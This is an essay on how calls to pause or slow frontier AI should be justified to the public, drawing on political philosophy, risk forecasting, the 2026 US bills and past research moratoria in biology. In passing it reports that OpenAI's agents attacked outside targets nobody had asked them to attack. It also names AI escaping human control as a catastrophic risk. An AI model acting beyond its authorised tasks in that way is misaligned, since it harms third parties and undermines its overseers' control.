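# Public justification for calls to pause advanced AI, and norms for publishing safety arguments

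## What a call to pause asks for and what it means to justify one publicly

A call to pause advanced AI is a request, or an order, that the people who build the most capable AI systems stop for a set time or until some condition is met. Researchers call these systems, and the work that produces them, frontier AI. The term covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. People who want a pause fear that AI systems will escape human control, or that someone will use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, before anyone knows how to prevent it. Much of the recent concern is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. Progress might then become too fast for people to supervise.

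During a pause, researchers give up work they value, companies may lose ground to rivals, and patients may wait longer for drugs that AI would have helped to find. Anyone who calls for a pause can therefore expect to be asked why. Political philosophers discuss how to answer well under the name of public justification, which means giving the people affected by a demand reasons that they can examine and could reasonably accept. How to do this in practice depends on who has to comply with the call and what they would have to do.

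### Who has to comply

The mildest call to pause is advice from one person to a researcher that their work is dangerous and should stop. The researcher can refuse and risk no more than an argument. Ben Goertzel got such advice in 2010, when he was building an open-source system meant to lead to human-level AI. In an essay on the site of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he recounts that it came from readers influenced by the Singularity Institute, an early AI risk organisation.

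A company can also halt its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer on the latest models it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.) OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended. These decisions were binding only on OpenAI's own staff.

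In 2023, the signers of the best-known open letter calling for a pause asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They had no power over the laboratories, but they added that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter therefore contained two requests, and a reader could agree that companies should stop while denying that the state should make them. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), written for a later US bill, quotes the request for a government moratorium.

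A law would make a pause compulsory. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and model reviews in place. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. Bernie Sanders, a US senator, announced the legislation on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

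Most of the philosophy of public justification applies directly only to the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains that the standard object of public justification is coercion, especially by the state. Gerald Gaus and Chad Van Schoelandt argue that people also have to justify the moral demands they make of one another, even when those demands aren't backed by force. On their view, someone who tells a researcher that she is wrong to continue owes her reasons of the right sort, while on the narrower view that person may owe her only ordinary honesty.

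### Pause, conditional pause and pacing

Calls also differ in what they ask people to do. An unconditional pause starts immediately or on a fixed date, regardless of what anyone has found about a particular model. The 2023 letter, for example, called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

A conditional pause starts when a stated trigger occurs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, committed the company to pause development once a model reached "Critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a then unreleased model, might have reached that level. The trigger can also be what other developers do. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it would expect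 to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, similarly said that progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

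People often mix these terms up. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the frontier companies settled on the blander word "pacing" while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI then offered its two-week pause as evidence of pacing. A month later, Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) presented statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as a call for "a pause", although Amodei and Altman had said they did not mean a halt.

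The confusion matters because each request needs different reasons. Someone who wants an unconditional pause has to show that everything above the line is too risky to train now, without relying on tests of systems that do not exist yet. They also have to say what the pause would be used for. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal failed on this point because models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Someone who wants a conditional pause has to defend the threshold, and somebody later has to show that a model has crossed it, usually with evidence that only the developer has. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Sanders and Casar say what would lift theirs. The signers of the 2023 letter gave a minimum length and asked that the pause be verifiable, but their core demand did not say who would adjudicate.

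Pacing may be the hardest of all to check. A halt is at least a definite event, but a company that says it is pacing claims to be moving more slowly than it otherwise would, and outsiders can observe only its actual speed.

### Publishing, checking and justifying

An argument is published when anyone can read it. It is checkable when its author has set out the premises, evidence and inferences so that someone who doubts it can test each one. Geoffrey Boulton, a geologist who led a study of open science, made much the same distinction for scientific evidence in the Royal Society's *Exploiting data revolution is key to scientific and economic progress*. He said evidence must be "accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable", and publishing ensures only that it is accessible.

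In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formal version of public justification, a coercive law *L* is justified to a public *P* exactly when every member *i* of *P* has sufficient reason, *R*<sub>i</sub>, to endorse *L*. The reason has a subscript because people may have different reasons for endorsing the same law. Most theorists also ask what people would have reason to accept if they were better informed and reasoned well, so one citizen cannot block a law by refusing to think about it.

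On this formal version, people only need to have the reasons, and nobody has to present them. That may be enough for a theory of legitimate law, but it is little help to a person who has just heard that she should stop her research, because she can't tell whether there is a good reason she hasn't seen or no reason at all. The more demanding version, in which somebody actually gives the reasons, is therefore the one that matters for calls to pause.

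An invented case shows how one of the three can happen without the others. An engineer wants a town to close its only bridge. She publishes a letter in the local paper, signed by forty colleagues, whose full text is "The bridge is dangerous and must close." Readers cannot test this claim because the letter gives no measurements and does not explain how the bridge would fail. She has published the claim but has done neither of the other two things.

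Suppose instead that she sends nothing to the newspaper and gives the bridge inspector a full report, with photographs of cracks, load figures and calculations. The inspector measures the cracks again and confirms that her argument is sound. But the drivers who now face a forty-minute detour have seen only a barrier across the road, not her report.

Publishing the report would not always help the drivers either. Suppose the report is correct and anyone can verify it, but it shows only that traffic will shorten the bridge's life by five years. The engineer wants the bridge closed because she loves old bridges. The drivers, whose ambulances cross it, can check all her figures and still have no reason to accept the closure.

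In a last version of the example, the inspector seals the photographs because they would show a saboteur where to place a charge. Years earlier, the town had debated and adopted a rule that the bridge closes for thirty days whenever two independent inspectors certify a serious crack. Drivers cannot test the evidence about this crack, but they can examine the rule and the inspectors' past record, and they could reasonably accept a closure on that basis. This justification is weaker than showing them the photographs, because it rests on trust in two people, but stronger than closing the bridge without explanation.

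### The question and three answers to it

When someone asks others to stop or slow AI research, what reasons do they owe, to whom, and in what form? Three common answers are in tension with one another.

One answer is that the reasons must be public before anyone is asked to stop. Goertzel replied along these lines in 2010. He had looked for a clear logical argument that advanced AI would probably end the human race and had not found one, and showing that a disaster is possible falls far short of showing that it is likely. One reason to favour this view is that the people asked to give up their work would lose out if the argument were mistaken, so they are the most motivated to find the mistake. An objection is that the evidence may be an information hazard, meaning true information that would do harm if it spread, for instance by helping someone build a weapon.

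Another answer is that private reasons suffice when publication is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) sets out the classic dispute. Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. This test applies to the principle, not to every fact, so it allows some secrecy. Police can openly defend a policy of unannounced raids on the mafia, even though announcing the date of a raid would defeat its purpose. Similarly, an agency can refuse even to confirm that a document exists, provided that the public has debated the permitted grounds for refusal and procedural checks are in place. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that even the doctrine permitting secrecy should stay fairly secret. Someone who openly asks others to halt can hardly follow Sidgwick,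 because the request leads people to ask for the reasons. The milder position, that facts may be secret if the principle is public, is open to abuse because someone with no argument can just as easily say "it is too dangerous to tell you."

The remaining answer places the burden of justification on those who build advanced AI rather than on those who object. The philosopher Stanley Benn wrote that "the burden of justification falls on the interferer", so the answer depends on who is interfering. A person who demands a halt interferes with researchers, but a company that trains a system it may be unable to control arguably interferes with everybody, and should then have to justify going ahead. OpenAI applied a rule like this to itself when it held back its largest training run for lack of evidence. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, sees no need for a coordinated version because he thinks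 each laboratory already has the responsibility, the incentive and, through legal liability, the pressure to train its models safely. It is also hard to decide how much proof to require. Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a powerful AI system safe in advance, and if he was right, a strict enough burden on builders would amount to a permanent ban.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

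An outsider could assess Goertzel's dispute by reasoning alone, because both sides argued from general considerations. In 2026 the heads and staff of the leading companies began asking for a slowdown themselves, based partly on evidence from inside their own laboratories.

In June, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so it released its own figures. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the most open-ended programming tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude.

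Critics could dispute what Anthropic inferred from its measurements, but they could not rerun the measurements. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Bentley University mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said the increase in AI-written code was evidence of a helpful tool rather than "a great leap", and he doubted that the call was sincere. The article also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before. These are reasons to want the figures confirmed by someone with no stake in the company, though they don't show that the figures are wrong.

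More calls followed within weeks. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support the development of tools for slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing: a sharp acceleration since about the summer, driven by AI's role in building AI, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Outsiders can read investigations of the incident, but the clearest evidence of the acceleration is in the companies' own records.

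A coordinated slowdown would also need the cooperation of people who reject it, including Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang told reporters that "the market forces are already there" and that no new laws were needed. Anyone who wants to bind their companies will have to give them reasons too, and competitors do not normally share their internal records with each other.

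## Deciding how much justification a call to pause owes

Zuckerberg and Huang reject a slowdown, but a legal pause on AI would bind their companies even if no one persuaded them. John Rawls and Gerald Gaus gave two of the best-known accounts of when the state may impose a law on people who reject the reasons for it. A legal pause would have trouble meeting the conditions of either account.

### What Rawls and Gaus require

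In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls started from the observation that people in a free society never stop disagreeing about religion and morality. Even intelligent, fair-minded people disagree, because the evidence is complicated and their experiences lead them to weigh it differently. Yet they all live under one set of laws that the state enforces in everyone's name. Rawls concluded that citizens may use this power over one another only on terms they sincerely believe the others could reasonably accept. In arguing about fundamental political questions, they should therefore rely on what he called public reason, meaning political values and kinds of evidence that people with different religions and philosophies can share. For example, a legislator who wants to outlaw a practice needs a reason other than that it is sinful.

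Rawls also limited the factual claims citizens may use in public justification. They may appeal to common sense and to the methods and conclusions of science, but only when these are not controversial. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, so if Rawls's rule is read literally, nobody could justify a pause by claiming that it will.

Like Benn, Gaus began with a presumption against coercion, so whoever interferes must justify it. In his account, stated most fully in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), each member of the public uses their own values and beliefs to compare the proposed law with having no law on the subject. If even one of them has reasoned adequately and has sufficient reason to prefer no law, the state may not impose it. Gaus did not need Rawls's shared stock of arguments, because people can endorse a law for completely different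 reasons, but he gave each person something close to a veto.

Suppose the public consists of two people. One is a safety researcher who thinks AI may well kill everyone, and the other is the head of a laboratory who has studied the same evidence and thinks the danger is tiny. The researcher prefers a two-year pause to no law, but the laboratory head does not, so the pause fails Gaus's test. A rule that laboratories must warn one another about dangerous accidents might pass, because the laboratory head would benefit from her rivals' warnings.

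Neither test applies much to advice. Rawls addressed his to judges, officials, candidates and citizens deciding how to vote. He exempted what he called the background culture, in which universities, churches and private associations argue in whatever terms they like. The readers who wrote to Goertzel in 2010 belonged to that culture, and they coerced nobody, since he was free to ignore them. The signers of the 2023 letter, however, asked for a government moratorium. That meant asking the state to use force, so they owed a justification for that force as well as for their worry.

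Critics have long objected that whether a law is publicly justified depends on who counts as a member of the public. If every actual person counts, one stubborn objector can defeat any law. Rawls therefore counted only reasonable people, who offer and keep fair terms and accept that others can disagree in good faith. Gaus counted people as they would be after adequate reasoning. But a theorist can settle the answer in advance by choosing how to idealise people. A slowdown may be justifiable to everyone, including Huang, if adequate reasoning about AI always leads to Amodei's level of concern, but it may not be justifiable to anyone who shares Huang's view if a person can reason adequately and still hold that view.

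The philosopher Steven Wall argued in 2002 that the requirement of public justification also defeats itself. Many reasonable people reject it because they think the state should act on the truth whether or not everyone can accept it, so the requirement fails its own test. Charles Larmore's answer is that the requirement rests on respect for persons, which does not depend on anyone's acceptance. David Estlund agreed that the requirement has to pass its own test and defined the people whose acceptance matters so that it does, but this raises the question of who counts again. Even if these answers make the view consistent, they don't make it neutral. Public justification is safer to use as a reason to give fair-minded doubters an argument they can examine than as a veto for each of them.

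### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, applied this standard to AI. They wrote that someone who gives odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because people are free to ignore the odds. But a policymaker who restricts people because of a forecast has to explain it to the public, and the forecaster has to supply the explanation. They argued that nobody can supply such an explanation for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, because none of the only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability works in this case.

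A forecaster can argue from past cases. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called the reference class. No such class exists for human extinction by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

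She can also deduce the probability from a model of how the world works. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how much energy a global catastrophe would take. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and human decisions. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show how likely loss of control is.

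That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at what they considered the best exercise of this kind, a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022. After participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the AI experts among them still gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of extinction by AI before 2100, with the middle half ranging from 0.25% to 12%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%.

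Track records can't show whose forecasts of very rare events to trust. Suppose two forecasters know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million predictions to have a 95% chance of outscoring her. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that published estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

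To argue that unreliable forecasts are not legitimate grounds for policy, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a principle close to Rawls's: the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a restriction depends on a probability, and a reasonable person can reject every available estimate of it, then the state has not justified the restriction. The conclusion covers only public policy, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Their argument therefore applies to the Sanders–Casar bill but not to OpenAI's decision to stop its own training for two weeks.

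### What the replies change

Defenders of forecasting answer that the alternative to numbers is vaguer language, which people understand in widely different ways. When one official calls a risk "negligible" and another calls it "serious", nobody can tell how far apart they are. Numbers also make disagreements easier to test. If one person gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will black out the American power grid within a decade, and another gives 80%, the outcome will count heavily against one of them. And forecasts without an obvious reference class are sometimes good. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and around 70% in the second week of February 2022, when some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

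All this supports using forecasts to organise disagreement, and it suggests that people should agree in advance on which events would change their minds. It gives less support to basing law on an estimate of extinction risk. The Ukraine forecast could be checked within weeks, and people made it while troops were visibly massing, but nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction.

A more damaging reply is that if no method can show that the danger is 10%, none can show that it is 0.001% either. A government that lets development continue because it considers the risk negligible is also acting on a belief that reasonable people reject, and it is exposing those people to the consequences. Unreliable estimates therefore count against a pause only if, as Gaus presumes, the state must justify restricting an activity but not permitting it. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor's statistical points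 are all correct, they do not settle whether that presumption should apply to an activity that may kill bystanders.

The uncertainty can also be expressed as a range instead of a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, she might estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But she can be sure of only one starred side in six, so the evidence for a star supports a probability of just 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so at most four could have stars, which gives 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents her ignorance, and it would shrink if she saw more sides.

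For AI, Lohn suggests that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who gives a 25% probability might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with strong evidence on both sides and no ignorance. Or she might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost no evidence either way, and get 25% from the one-to-three odds between the first two numbers. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

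Experts can dispute their triplets just as they dispute their probabilities, so the method does not remove the disagreement that Narayanan and Kapoor described. But it does show what a dispute is about. Two people could agree on every number and still disagree about a pause because they place the burden of proof differently. Someone who thinks the state may restrict people only on positive evidence will look at Belief, which may be tiny for extinction by AI, while someone who thinks developers should first rule out disaster will look at Plausibility, which may be close to one.

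### Putting the burden on developers

People who want developers to carry the burden of justification argue from consent. A mountaineer may risk her own life without anyone's permission, but hardly any of the people whom an uncontrollable AI system would endanger have agreed to the risk, and they could not avoid it by declining to use the product. Their lives and liberties matter too, so a presumption in favour of liberty does not automatically favour the developer. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence follows this reasoning in calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely.

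Most countries already regulate medicines this way. A manufacturer has to show regulators that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and regulators can keep it off the market without proving that it is dangerous. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is partly similar. It would require developers above a certain level of computing power to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and, as Biometric Update reports, would let them deploy a model only if they complied.

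However, consent cannot be the only test. Every driver imposes a small risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a rule against all such risks would ban driving. Some risks must therefore be permissible without consent, because they are small enough or bring enough benefit to the people who bear them. Deciding whether AI development is one of them requires an estimate of its danger, even if shifting the burden of proof changes who loses when that estimate is poor.

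The precautionary principle is meant to help people act sensibly before good estimates exist. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is modest, and it answers anyone who would wait for proof before doing anything. Stronger versions require anyone proposing a risky activity to prove first that it is safe.

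The main objection to the precautionary principle, developed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that a strong version forbids everything, including the precaution. Slowing AI might delay a cure for a disease that kills millions, or let a less careful developer take the lead. These harms are also serious and possibly irreversible, and nobody can prove that a pause would not cause them. People who think the principle gives clear advice have usually considered the dangers on only one side.

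Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) contains a narrower version that avoids this. He borrowed from Rawls, who thought it could be rational to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome under three conditions: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could not accept some of the outcomes the other options might produce. Gardiner added that the feared outcome must be realistic, which excludes alien invasions, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor's main finding, that the probabilities are unreliable, thus meets one of the conditions for caution. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because a patient with a fatal illness cares a great deal about what faster AI research might bring, and the cautious option guarantees her very little.

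### Working out when a pause is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to show how much the danger has to justify and how much the pause itself does. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without a pause, *r* the share of that chance which the pause would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the pause. On average the pause prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth its cost when

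*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that the pause costs 2% of one year's world output and that the catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 100 years' output. If the pause removes a tenth of the danger, the break-even chance of catastrophe is 0.02 ÷ (0.1 × 100) = 0.002, or 0.2%. The threshold rises in proportion as the pause becomes less effective:

| Share of the danger the pause removes (*r*) | Chance of catastrophe at which it breaks even (*p*) |
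|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 20% |

By these thresholds, a pause that removes 10% of the danger is worthwhile even at the superforecasters' median risk estimate of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament. A pause that removes 1% is worthwhile at the AI experts' median of 3% but not at the superforecasters'. A pause that removes 0.1% is not worthwhile at either median, at the 12% that marked the top quarter of the experts, or at the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of somewhat over 10%. The two medians differ by a factor of eight, while the values of *r* in the table differ by a factor of a hundred, so people who argue only about how dangerous AI is may be arguing about the smaller uncertainty.

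*r* depends on who stops and what they do in the meantime. If half of the danger comes from developers who would comply, and they would use the time to remove a fifth of their share, *r* is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If only a tenth of the danger comes from developers who would comply, and they would remove just a hundredth of it, *r* is 0.1%. If the pause mainly lets developers who are more reckless catch up, *r* is negative, and no level of danger would justify the pause. So someone who calls for a pause needs to show not only that AI is dangerous, but also that there are reasons to think enough developers would stop and the time would be useful.

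Assuming a larger loss lowers the formula's threshold without limit. If the loss is set at 10,000 years' output, a pause that removes a tenth of the danger breaks even at a probability of 0.002%, which is far below anything forecasters can distinguish from zero. Anyone who bases a call to pause on an enormous loss should say so and show how the result changes with a smaller one. The formula also adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that explanation matters most when the burdens are uneven, as with a restriction on openly released AI models, which would burden some people and companies far more than others. The people a pause burdens most can have a fair complaint even if its expected gains exceed its expected losses.

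### What the government would have to prove

In 2026, American legislators considered what the government should have to show before it could block a particular model, a narrower version of the question of proof. The main bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

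The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. "Imminent" means present or impending.

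This avoids much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection because nobody has to estimate the chance of human extinction, and a harm to 50 people is similar enough to past accidents and attacks for officials to find relevant evidence. Lohn notes, for example, that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. Elsewhere, however, the House of Representatives bill would require the largest developers to retain licensed outside assessors, who would judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking the probability and size of both into account. For the rarest dangers, the assessors would need the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can defend.

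In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both by explaining in writing why there is no time. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government would have to hand over all the information it relied on, and it would have the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.

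The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. The Secretary must publish final orders and justify any redactions. Congress would receive a provisional order within three days, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish it, so the public might wait several weeks for an official explanation. As with the sealed photographs of the bridge, people can examine the rule in advance and somebody checks the evidence, although here the Secretary's own department checks it first.

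Anthropic preferred to have a court decide whether to block a model. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September and visibly unfinished. The danger that could trigger a block is much the same as in the FRONTIER Act. A model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). But the Commerce Department could not issue the order itself. It would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case of its own, separate from any independent evaluator's findings, as *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains. The judge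 would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What comes first | A preliminary determination by the Secretary | A detailed case before a judge |
| Length of the first suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
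| Role of the courts | Can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | Decide every question afresh |
| Harm done by stopping the model | Not part of the emergency test | The court must consider it |

Both bills put the burden of proof on the government and set almost the same threshold of danger, but they differ on whether the model can be off while the facts are still in doubt. The FRONTIER Act allows this, so a developer who turns out to be right can lose several weeks of business. Anthropic's draft keeps the model on until the government convinces a judge, so the public is exposed to the danger in the meantime if the government turns out to be right.

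Safety advocates attacked the draft for this reason, complaining that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected in particular to the last row of the table. The draft would explicitly require the court to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, which is *C* in the break-even formula. It would not explicitly require the court to consider the loss that a block would prevent. The government must prove that the danger meets a threshold, but the draft does not say how to weigh the size of that danger against *C* once it has done so.

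Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called the power to halt a model substantial and said the law should guard against its abuse, but agreed that the standard of proof must not be so strict that the government could never use the power in a real emergency. Anthropic had some reason to worry about abuse, because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June without a procedure of this kind. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, replied that officials must be able to block a model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI are irreversible. He agreed that a formal mechanism with a quick court challenge would be better than what happened in June.

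His reply is persuasive for short suspensions, since a developer can recover from a mistaken one and the victims of a catastrophe cannot. It weakens as the suspension goes on, because by the second or third renewal the government has had months to gather evidence and the costs to the developer and its customers have grown. A statute could therefore let officials act quickly at first and require them to convince an independent judge before a long extension. The FRONTIER Act does this only in part. It requires a new written finding for each renewal, but courts would still review it under a lenient standard.

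Any standard of proof also depends on who can see the evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the government's only source inside a laboratory would probably be the evaluator the laboratory chose. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would require them to hold a federal licence and prove their independence from the industry. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. If the evaluator misses the danger or stays quiet to keep its client, the Commerce Department may never learn that it has a case.

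## What research moratoria in other sciences put on record

Biologists and physicists had to decide who should see their evidence long before AI companies did. Three times since 1974, biologists have asked one another not to do a particular kind of experiment. Physicists considered whether a bomb test and two particle colliders might destroy the world, then went ahead with all three. What the scientists published, and when, varied greatly from case to case.

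### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up a plan to insert DNA from a tumour virus. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that other scientists were requesting materials for the same kind of experiment.

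In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signers wanted the deferral to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. For inserting other animal DNA, they asked for caution rather than deferral. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

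The letter is about a page long and contains no measurements of harm. Its signers acknowledged that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Even so, any molecular biologist could check their reasoning, because they cited published experiments and well-known facts about *E. coli*. The signers, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, also agreed to defer the experiments they were asking others to defer.

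Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers present, and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment suited to its risk. Containment meant physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976.

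The NIH later relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that the hazards were smaller than feared. James Watson, one of the signers, came to regret the whole affair. But the signers had claimed only that nobody had evaluated the danger, which was true, and asked for a short delay to evaluate it. A call that modest can be justified even if the danger turns out to be small.

Asilomar was less successful at justifying the research to people outside science. The organisers left deliberate misuse and most ethical questions off the agenda, and nearly everyone who voted was a scientist. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents from outside the field. The panel studied the NIH guidelines, heard from both sides and recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards. It could do this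 because the guidelines and the arguments about them were public.

### Bird flu that spreads through the air

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Each group made a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans, and submitted a paper to a leading journal.

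The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, read both manuscripts. In December 2011, it recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The members feared that a terrorist might use the details, or that another laboratory might make the virus and let it escape.

A month later, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days. They maintained that the work was safe and would help countries prepare for a pandemic, and said they were stopping to give governments and the public time to discuss it.

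Outsiders had trouble judging the dispute because both sides' claims depended on the missing details. They would have needed to see the list of mutations to know whether it would help health workers spot a dangerous strain and whether it would help a terrorist.

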